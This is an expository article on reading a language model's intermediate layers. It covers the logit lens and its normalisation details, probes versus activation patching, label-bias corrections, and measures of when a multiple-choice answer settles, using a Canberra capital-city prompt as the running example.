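# Reading a language model's answer layer by layer: the logit lens, probes and the stability of internal evidence

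## Answer positions, layers and candidate answers

A language model computes each piece of text it writes in a series of layers, and anyone with the model's weights can inspect its internal state after each one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use this access to track how an answer develops. After each layer, they score the possible answers and note which scores highest. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question.

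```
What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney
(B) Canberra
(C) Melbourne
(D) Perth
The correct option is: (
```

A competent model continues with "B". But Sydney is the popular wrong guess, and a layer-by-layer record might show "A" ahead for the first half of the model and "B" ahead after that. The last line of the example comes from the prompt that *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used to test four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In its records, the order of the options changes often in the early layers, so it makes sense to ask at which layer one option overtakes another.

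### From the prompt to a letter

The model splits the prompt into tokens, each of which can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The layers update these vectors in turn. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Qwen3-4B has 36, and GPT-3 has 96. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

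A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of these models on this fact. They call the running vector the residual stream, and define it as the sum of the original token vector and everything the previous layers have put out. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

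$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of layer k's two components, attention and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Whatever a layer adds to the sum stays there until a later layer cancels it. So if "A" leads after layer 12 and "B" leads after layer 20, at least one of layers 13 to 20 must have added a vector that favours "B" over "A".

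The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on reading out models' intermediate states, a position's vector starts out with hardly any information beyond which token stands there. The Canberra prompt ends with an opening bracket, so anything the vector at that position later contains about Australia, Canberra or the letter "B" has to arrive through attention.

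After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, writes the step as

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_{L,T})$$

where L is the last layer, T the last token position, LN the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding. The entries of z are logits, the tokens' raw scores. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

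$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. A candidate whose logit is two units above a rival's is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

Suppose the logits for "B", "A", "C" and "D" are 6, 4, 3 and 2. Softmax over those four alone gives "B" 83% and "A" 11%. Now suppose the token "The" has a logit of 9. Including it in the softmax lowers "B" to below 5%, and the model will most likely begin a sentence instead of naming a letter. The ratio of "B" to "A" stays the same. Many evaluations normalise over the option letters only, as does *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of tokenisation in multiple-choice tests. In such an evaluation, the 83% is "B"'s share of the options' combined probability.

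*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) formally defines the restricted distribution in a way that also covers longer answers. The definition adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's successive tokens, pools the different wordings that count as the same answer, and normalises over the chosen set of answers. The result depends on which answers and wordings the researcher listed, and the paper describes it as "not an unrestricted semantic belief distribution".

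### Why researchers look at the last position of a multiple-choice prompt

The unembedding applies at every position, so the model also computes a prediction after "Australia" and after "Sydney", but the prompt already contains the tokens that follow those words. Only the prediction at the end of the prompt adds a new token. The final "(" is therefore the answer position, the token position whose output is the first token of the model's answer. The model computes the letter from the last hidden state at this position. Earlier positions can affect the letter only through attention, but they may still matter a great deal. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports evidence that the winning option is present at earlier positions before its letter appears at the answer position.

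All of this assumes that the next token is the answer, and the prompt has to ensure that it is. A model may open with "I believe the answer is A", so that its first token is part of the phrasing rather than the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this first-token misalignment. The paper also describes a subtler failure, in which the first token is a valid label but serves a grammatical purpose, as "A" does when it opens a sentence as an article. Ending the prompt with an unfinished phrase and an open bracket makes both failures less likely. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which studies short factual answers without option letters, found the same problem in models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Given a bare question, they often began with a narrating token, so the answer no longer came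 first. To fix this, the paper put three worked examples before every question.

A researcher must also pick the right token for each candidate. In Llama 3.1, the letter "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space before it is token 423. Each has its own row in the unembedding and its own logit. *Mind the Gap* compared the two conventions across 15 models and found that the choice could shift measured accuracy by up to 11% and change which model ranked first. A layer-by-layer record has the same problem at every point, since the curve for the wrong variant tracks a token the model is not about to produce. After "(", the bare letter is the natural choice. Even then, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, an intermediate layer may favour "b" or "second", which mean the same option as "B" but are not counted.

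With those precautions, multiple choice is a convenient setting. Researchers can compare four logits instead of many thousands, each candidate is usually one token, and the correct answer is known. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, which is a baseline for each layer. Researchers can also reorder the options without changing the question.

Answering with a letter gives the model a second task. It has to settle on Canberra and also produce the letter beside it. Wong and colleagues stress that a wrong answer can come from either part, and they cite earlier findings that models are biased towards particular labels such as "A" and that the order of the options affects their answers. In the Canberra example, an early lead for "A" might therefore come from a bias towards the letter rather than towards Sydney. Relabelling the options helps to distinguish these causes, because if Sydney becomes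 "C" and "A" still has the early lead, Sydney was not the cause.

### Layers are not written steps

The layers in a curve are steps of one forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output that yields one token. All 36 points on a curve from Qwen3-4B come before the first letter of its answer, when the model has written nothing. The curve therefore does not show written reasoning in which the model considers "A" and then rejects it.

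When a model reasons in text before answering, each token of that text takes its own forward pass. The answer position then comes after the reasoning, so a curve taken there covers only the last pass. "B" might lead from the earliest layers simply because the preceding sentence names Canberra as the capital. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested only direct answers and list the absence of written reasoning as a limitation.

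### Three claims in the word "decision"

People often describe these curves by saying that the model "decides" or "commits" at some layer. This wording suggests that a candidate answer is readable, predictive and used at that layer, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. A candidate is *readable* at a layer if some procedure can recover it from the hidden state there. It is *predictive* if the recovered candidate is the one the model later outputs. It is *used* if later layers depend on it, so that removing or changing it would change the output.

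Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention. The most common is activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". When a hidden state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces one from this run, the model answers "Paris" instead.

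Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can detect. If the prompts name landmarks in two different cities, patching will find the parts of the model that handle the landmark but miss any part that only registers that a place name should follow.

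A candidate answer read from an intermediate layer can reflect something real about the hidden state without predicting the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which philosophy graduate students inspected Llama-3.1-8B. One student wrote a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and left "pilot" without a partner. "Steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, but the top candidate at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

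Intermediate scores can predict a model's answer well even when that answer is usually wrong. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the option Qwen3-4B would eventually output had an average rank of 1.05 out of four at layer 25 of 36, where accuracy was 40%.

It is harder to tell whether a model uses the information that can be read from its hidden states, because that takes an experiment. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on strings of nested brackets, a task whose correct solution is fully known. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the opening bracket it matches. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on hidden states, could recover how deeply nested each position was. But removing the depth direction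 from the hidden states caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link.

The probe could clearly read depth, but the prediction did not need depth in the place where the probe found it. The model may still use depth, since further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the same information helps steer the attention link. The result also comes from models with only two layers and one attention head per layer.

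*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a similar gap in models of up to 12 billion parameters, tracked during training. In the largest model, how strongly hidden states expressed the target variable along a probe's direction grew about 57-fold. The effect of that direction on the answer score never exceeded 0.016 in any model. For the two largest models, this is below the paper's noise floor of about 0.03, so the result sets an upper bound on the effect but cannot show that it is zero.

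States can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from them. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, yet patching those states flipped the prediction. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the states at the objects' positions, but those states no longer affected the output. Searching only for states that probes could read would therefore have selected ones that didn't affect the prediction and missed ones that did.

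In the Canberra prompt, the three properties coincide only after the last layer. Only the normalisation and the unembedding remain at that point, so the highest-scoring token is readable, is the most probable output, and is the most probable because of the scores being read. At layer 20, a token can still have one of these properties without the others. To test whether the model uses the hidden state there, a researcher could run a second prompt with Canberra under (A) and Sydney under (B), take the hidden state at the final "(" after layer 20, and copy it into the original run. If the output changes from "B" to "A", the state at that layer was enough to determine the letter. If the output stays "B", later layers are retrieving the answer again from earlier positions, and a lead for "B" at layer 20 did not determine the output. Even a change to "A" would not show that the part of the hidden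 state that made the letter readable caused the change, because the copy transfers the whole state and that part is only a fraction of it.

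## Scoring the candidates at each layer with the logit lens

To say that "A" leads at layer 12 of the Canberra prompt, a researcher has to turn the hidden state at that layer into scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D". The logit lens does this by applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a full set of logits for that layer and requires no training.

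The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The post examined a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 entries, and converted those states into scores for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. A reasonable guess usually appeared in the middle layers, and later layers refined it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Sometimes the answer appeared late, as when a text began to repeat the phrase "when people say plasma" and the second "plasma" became the top-scoring token only in the very last layers. nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" as a caveat, because the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

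### The formula and its built-in check

The lens takes the model's output formula and puts $h_\ell$, the hidden state at the answer position after layer ℓ, in place of the last one:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}}$$

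Here d is the number of entries and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2's older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. The unembedding then takes the dot product of the normalised state with each token's row. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the rows for "A" and "B", the gap between the two candidates is

$$z_{\ell,B} - z_{\ell,A} = (w_B - w_A) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

So the gap measures how far the normalised state points along a single direction, the difference between the two rows.

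The formula includes the normalisation because, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, training fitted the unembedding to normalised states. Without the division, doubling every entry of the hidden state would double every lead, even though the state's direction would be unchanged. A curve could then climb just because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Leaving out the gain γ can also change which candidate is ahead, because γ weights some entries more than others.

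Published formulas differ on whether they show the normalisation step. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) and *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) include it, but *LLM Microscope* (2025) and the survey by Barez and colleagues give only $W_U h_\ell$. The shorter formula may be shorthand for code that does normalise, so anyone comparing numbers across papers should check the code.

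At the last layer the formula is the model's own output computation, so the lens must reproduce the real logits exactly, and any mismatch is a bug. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which studies why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produces words that the prompt forbids, runs this check on every prompt. The paper's first version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and Rana reran all the experiments with corrected code. The mistake is easy to make because some software libraries return the last hidden state already normalised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, avoids it by skipping normalisation for vectors that have just come out of a normalisation layer.

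Passing the check shows that the code handles the last layer correctly, but not that a readout at layer 12 means anything, because the model produces no real output there to compare it with.

### One layer in numbers

Suppose the lens gives these logits after layer 20 of the Canberra prompt: A 12.1, B 13.4, C 11.8 and D 12.0. The strongest rival of "B" is "A", so "B" has a lead of 13.4 − 12.1 = 1.3. Its probability among the four candidates is

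$$p_B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.3} + e^{-1.6} + e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.58$$

Adding 5 to all four logits changes neither figure. If the token "the" has a logit of 20, the full-vocabulary probability of "B" is at most about $e^{13.4-20}$, or 0.14%.

### Which number to plot

The choice of measure matters more when there are several layers. In the made-up example below, "the" scores 20 at every layer, and all tokens not shown score too low to matter.

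| Measure for "B" | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C, D | 12.1, 13.4, 11.8, 12.0 | 17.1, 18.4, 16.8, 17.0 | 18.5, 18.4, 16.8, 17.0 |
| Raw logit | 13.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Lead | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Rank among candidates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank in the vocabulary | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability among candidates | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Probability over the vocabulary | 0.14% | 15% | 13% |

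Between layers 20 and 21, the full probability of "B" grows about a hundredfold, but the candidates' scores relative to one another do not change. Between layers 21 and 22, "A" overtakes "B", although the raw logit of "B" stays the same and its full probability barely changes. The important change would therefore appear to happen at layer 21 in a plot of full probability and at layer 22 in a plot of ranks.

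Ranks also discard the margins between scores. If the scores of "A" and "B" stay within 0.05 of each other for ten layers, their ranks may still swap at every layer. If a candidate's lead shrinks from 8 to 0.1, its rank stays at 1. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal locate their "hard decision layer" by the largest improvement in the average rank of the eventual answer, so their method identifies when that answer moves up the order but doesn't measure how far ahead it is. When candidates are ranked against the whole vocabulary, a small change in score may also move a low-ranked candidate by thousands of places, because thousands of tokens can have similar logits.

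Converting logits to probabilities compresses large leads. With two candidates, a logit lead of 5 gives the leader a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%, so a lead could fall from 10 to 5 without any visible change in a plot of the probabilities.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* plots both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a layer pushes one candidate below the average token. Softmax hides this change because both probabilities are close to zero. Probabilities put different models on one scale and distinguish a gain for one candidate from a rise across the whole vocabulary. The paper also plots the highest-scoring token outside the candidates, which would have shown "the" in the example. By contrast, Lincroft and colleagues describe the standard display as a grid showing each state's top token and one number, such as its probability or rank.

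Rana's results show why one measure is not enough. The full probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero through layers 0 to 21 of the 28-layer model and rose sharply only after that. The word could still have led all the alternatives before layer 22 while other tokens held nearly all the probability, as "B" does at layer 20 in the table. The lead is the most direct measure for comparing named candidates, and a plot of full probability beside it shows whether any of them is close to becoming the output.

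### Which tokens stand for a candidate

"B" and "Canberra" name the same option, but their curves can differ. The curve for "Canberra" might rise earlier than the curve for "B" if the hidden state contains the city before the letter, or it might stay low throughout because the prompt asks for a letter and the model is not about to write a city name.

A curve that tracks only the requested labels can miss an earlier phase in which other labels score highly. When prompts in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the lens on Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first, and the letters in the prompt overtook them only in a late layer. The style of label matters too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found a sharper change in ranks with letters or Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals, even though every label was a single token.

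Whether the label token should include a leading space depends on how the prompt ends. For prompts ending in "Answer:", *Mind the Gap* recommends scoring the letter together with its leading space. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% this way and 61.5% when the space was part of the prompt and the label token was only the letter. Numbered options gave identical results both ways because the tokeniser splits a space and a digit into two tokens.

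Instead of choosing one form, a researcher can pool several. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, combine "Yes" with and without its leading space. Rana pools up to eight spellings of each word, varying the capitals and the space, when measuring how likely the model is to produce it. Adding up logits would be wrong, since it is the probabilities of separate tokens that add. The pooled logit for a candidate with forms V is therefore

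$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}$$

If "B" has a logit of 13.4 and the version with a space has 13.0, the pooled logit is about 13.9. Pooling can also give a candidate probability that has nothing to do with the question. Adding "b" to candidate B means adding "a" to candidate A, and "a" is also an English article. "Second" can likewise refer to option B or to a unit of time.

The hidden state at the answer position predicts only the first token of the answer, so Rana scores a target of several tokens by its first token. The main results held when Rana repeated the analysis on just the 1,071 of the 2,500 prompts whose target was a single token in its preferred spelling.

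First-token scoring cannot distinguish candidates that start with the same token. If "New York" and "New Delhi" both start with the token "New", they have the same logit at every layer, so the lead between them is always zero. That flat line is a result of tokenisation and gives no evidence about the model's answer. One remedy is to add "New" to the prompt and compare "York" with "Delhi" at the next position. Another is to label the options with letters, but this brings back the problem of matching letters to options.

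### Preferences for particular labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 is biased toward answers that are frequent among the prompt's worked examples, answers that come near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in the training data. In a topic-classification test where every topic was equally frequent, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

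"Calibrate Before Use" measured GPT-3's preference for some labels over others by replacing the review with "N/A" in a prompt that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The paper then divided each label's probability on a real input by its average probability when the input was "N/A", "[MASK]" or blank. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

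Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so the equivalent correction for a lens curve is

$$\tilde z_{\ell,i} = z_{\ell,i} - z^{\text{N/A}}_{\ell,i}$$

for candidate i at layer ℓ. Suppose the Canberra prompt, with "N/A" in place of the question and the cities, gives A 11.0, B 12.1, C 11.0 and D 11.0 at layer 20. Subtracting these from the earlier logits leaves 1.1, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0. "B" still leads, but by 0.2 instead of 1.3, and its share among the candidates drops from 58% to 32%.

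Both sets of logits must come from the same layer because the preference may vary with depth. Halawi and colleagues set a precedent when they read 11 models layer by layer on text-classification tasks. For tasks with two labels, they counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability exceeded that label's median over the dataset, so a label gets no advantage from scoring high on every input. This method assumes that both labels are correct equally often.

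The content-free prompt has since proved unreliable for multiple choice. With Llama-3.1-8B, Bhatt and Ivanova found that it raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-option MMLU questions, where it also made the model choose letters less evenly. A prompt full of "N/A" looks little like a real exam question, so it may bring out a different label preference than real questions do. Their own method subtracts each label's average log-probability over about 100 real questions, chosen so that every label is correct equally often. On the same MMLU questions, it changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

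These corrections also transfer poorly. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction computed for one model to another of the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The share was also about 10% when they changed the prompt format, and 22% when they changed the dataset. They did not test transfer between layers, but their results give little reason to reuse a final-layer correction at layer 12.

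Rotating the options avoids the artificial prompt. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes PriDe, a method that runs a small set of questions through the model once for each rotation, so that every option appears under every letter. Any advantage "A" keeps across the rotations comes from the letter or its place in the list, and PriDe divides it out of the scores for the remaining questions.

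Removing a general preference for "A" still leaves the answers dependent on the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks and counted the questions on which the chosen option changed when the options were rotated. Correcting for a general letter preference spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters but removed almost none of the changes. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third, partly by settling on the same wrong option each time. The questions most likely to change were those where the two leading options had similar probabilities. When a curve shows only a narrow lead, a researcher therefore learns more from repeating the whole record under several option orders than from subtracting one fixed preference.

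Corrected scores no longer match the model's output at the last layer, so the check on the code has to come before the correction. The raw curve shows when the letter that the model will output takes the lead, while the corrected curve shows when the hidden state favours that letter by more than the model's general preference for it.

### The assumption of shared coordinates

The lens assumes that middle layers store information in the coordinates that the unembedding uses, but the architecture does not guarantee this. As nostalgebraist observed, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, in which case the lens would return gibberish. Shared coordinates are still plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream, so anything it leaves alone keeps its old coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small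 changes over a few drastic ones. These facts do not establish how well the lens works at a given layer of a given model.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) restates the assumption as setting to zero everything that the later layers add to the residual stream. If those layers add much the same vector whatever the prompt, leaving it out makes the readout at layer ℓ wrong by a predictable amount.

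The lens failed in some models. It gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. At more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. Belrose and colleagues also compared the average probability each token received from the lens with the average it received from the model's actual output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits.

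A distortion of this kind can look like a label preference. For example, "A" may be ahead at layer 10 on every question because of how the lens treats that layer. Subtracting each label's average score at the same layer removes the part that is constant across questions, whether it comes from the model or from the lens. The subtraction cannot recover information that the layer stores along different directions from the final layer. Tuned and Jacobian lenses try to recover it by first mapping each layer's states into the final layer's coordinates.

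Some researchers leave out the layers they trust least. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. This guards against misleading scores, but the answer may already be present in earlier layers where the lens cannot read it. Kongmanee notes that the correct answer may still be decodable from a layer where its lens score is low. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, for example, copying Olmo 7B Instruct's hidden state after layer 24 from one run into another was enough to change the letter the model chose, yet the largest rises in that letter's lens score came at layers 26 and 29.

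## Measuring whether a lead is stable

Scoring the candidate answers after every layer gives a curve with one point per layer. To compare hundreds of curves, researchers reduce each one to a few numbers, but different numbers can support opposite conclusions about the same curve. The three made-up curves below are for an eight-layer model. Each shows the lead of the model's final answer, which is negative wherever a rival scores higher.

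| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Spiking | 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rising curve stays near zero for four layers, then climbs and remains high. The spiking curve jumps at layer 2, is below zero from layer 3 to layer 6 because a rival is ahead, and recovers at the end. The noisy curve stays within 0.3 of zero throughout.

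### Five measures of a single curve

The measures need a threshold τ, the smallest lead that counts. The answer is ahead at a layer if its lead is positive and at least τ, and behind if its lead is negative and at most −τ.

- The peak layer has the largest lead, provided that this lead reaches τ.
- The first layer in front is the earliest layer at which the answer is ahead.
- The settling layer is the first layer from which the answer stays ahead through to the output.
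- The number of reversals counts the switches between ahead and behind, skipping layers where the answer is neither.
- The area under the lead curve adds up the leads across layers.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compute the areas above and below zero separately, because one curve can have a lot of both. With $m_\ell$ for the lead at layer ℓ and a threshold added, the two areas are

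$$A^+ = \sum_\ell \max(m_\ell - \tau,\, 0), \qquad A^- = \sum_\ell \max(-m_\ell - \tau,\, 0)$$

| Measure | τ | Rising | Spiking | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| | 1 | 7 | 2 | none |
| First layer in front | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 | 5 | 2 | never |
| Settling layer | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| | 1 | 5 | 8 | never |
| Reversals | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Area above | 0 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
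| | 1 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Area below | 0 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spiking curve peaks at layer 2 but settles only at layer 7 or 8. Reporting only the peak would place the model's choice near the start of the network, even though a rival answer led for the next four layers. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found such early peaks in real models and identified them by checking where the lasting lead began.

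At threshold 0, the noisy curve settles at layer 5, one layer after the rising curve and two before the spiking one. Every curve has a settling layer at this threshold, because the final answer leads at the last layer by definition. If the leads at earlier layers were independent coin tosses, the final answer would stay ahead for an average of one layer before the last, so noise would usually settle very late. But layers are not independent, because they all add to the same residual stream. A slight preference for the letter "B" can therefore persist from layer to layer and make noise appear to settle much earlier.

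Threshold 0 also gives the rising curve the most reversals, all of them between leads of 0.2 or less. Threshold 1 removes them, but a small change in a lead can still change the count. The spiking curve has two reversals at threshold 1 because its lowest point is exactly −1.0, and it would have none if that point were −0.99. Reporting results at several thresholds is therefore safer.

The lead curve of the final answer can miss reversals. When "B" is behind, "A" and "C" may trade first place without changing the sign of B's lead, so counting every reversal requires the scores of all candidates. Questions with two possible answers avoid this problem because the lead changes sign every time one answer overtakes the other. For example, in *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an object was in an image and used a tuned lens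 to follow the logits of "yes" and "no" through the layers.

The area depends heavily on the late layers, where leads tend to be largest. In the rising curve, layers 5 to 8 contribute 11.5 of the total area of 11.8. A single spike can also dominate. In the spiking curve, layer 2 accounts for more than half the area above zero. A model with 80 layers has more terms to add than one with 32, so comparisons between models should use the area divided by the number of layers.

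Hu and colleagues also propose a "change of mind" measure, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer. It is the correct answer's largest deficit at any layer, minus any deficit that remains at the output. If the final answers in the example were correct and each had a single rival, the rising curve would score 0.2, the spiking curve 1.0 and the noisy curve 0.1. On questions about capital cities, the measure was generally higher when the wrong answer was tempting, such as Chicago for Illinois.

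### Other definitions of settling

The settling layer has several names. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, calls it "decision depth", and Hu and colleagues call their version "time to decision". The definitions also differ, which can move the result by many layers.

Geiping's version, the decision depth, is the earliest layer from which the model's final top token stays ahead of the whole vocabulary. In the Canberra prompt, "B" might beat the other three letters from layer 20 on, while "the" outscores all four through layer 26. The settling layer among the candidates would then be 20, but the decision depth would be later than 26. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured six open models this way and found that tokens settled late in most of them. Late settling across the whole vocabulary does not rule out an early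 lead among the candidate answers.

Time to decision is measured for the correct answer, even when the model chooses another. If the model never favours the correct answer, Hu and colleagues assign the last layer, so the question gets the same value as one where the correct answer takes the lead only at the last layer. Anyone reusing the measure should check the formula, because the text describes the start of a consistent preference, but the printed formula takes a maximum, which would return the last layer for every question the model gets right.

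*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares distributions instead of top tokens. It computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, between each layer's lens distribution and the final one. It defines "settling depth" as the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is 0.5 or less. The paper describes this as a strict notion of settling, but the smallest divergence so far can never rise, so the formula finds the first layer with a divergence of 0.5 or less, even if later layers exceed 0.5. If the divergences over eight layers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the settling depth is 2, although the distribution stays close to the final one only from layer 7.

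*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same divergence but sets a separate threshold for each model architecture, so a difference in settling layers between two architectures could come partly from their different thresholds.

The settling layer can also depend on the readout. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) gives an example from OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model, with readings at every fourth layer. The model's final prediction stayed the top token from layer 24 under the logit lens, from layer 20 under the Jacobian lens, and from layer 16 under the paper's own method, which carries the state through the later layers.

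Comparisons between groups of tokens may depend less on the choice of lens than the layer numbers do. In five Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that predictions of rare tokens converged later than those of common ones under both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The gap under the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the gap under the logit lens.

### Why the average curve can mislead

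Suppose the lead of the final answer jumps from 0 to 4 at layer 3 on half the questions and at layer 7 on the other half. No question has a lead of 2 at any layer, but the mean curve over eight layers is 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, which looks as if the lead builds gradually, half at layer 3 and the rest at layer 7. If the jumps are instead spread evenly over layers 3 to 7, the mean curve is 0, 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4, 4. This curve rises steadily, although the lead on every question still jumps in a single step.

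In the first case, the mean settling layer is 5, but no question settles there. Error bars may not reveal the problem, because many plots show the standard error of the mean, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 10,000 questions, the standard error at layer 5 would be 0.02, while the two halves of the dataset would still be 4 logits apart. A histogram of settling layers would show the two groups, as would a plot of the individual curves as thin lines behind the mean.

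For the same reason, the "hard decision layer" that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal locate from average ranks describes a set of questions as a whole and may not hold for any single one.

Curves that never settle also make it harder to average the settling layer. At threshold 1, the rising curve settles at layer 5, the spiking curve settles at layer 8, and the noisy curve never settles. Dropping the noisy curve gives a mean settling layer of 6.5, and assigning it the last layer gives 7. Neither mean shows that one curve in three never settled, so researchers should report that share separately.

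### Stability across prompts, option orders and random seeds

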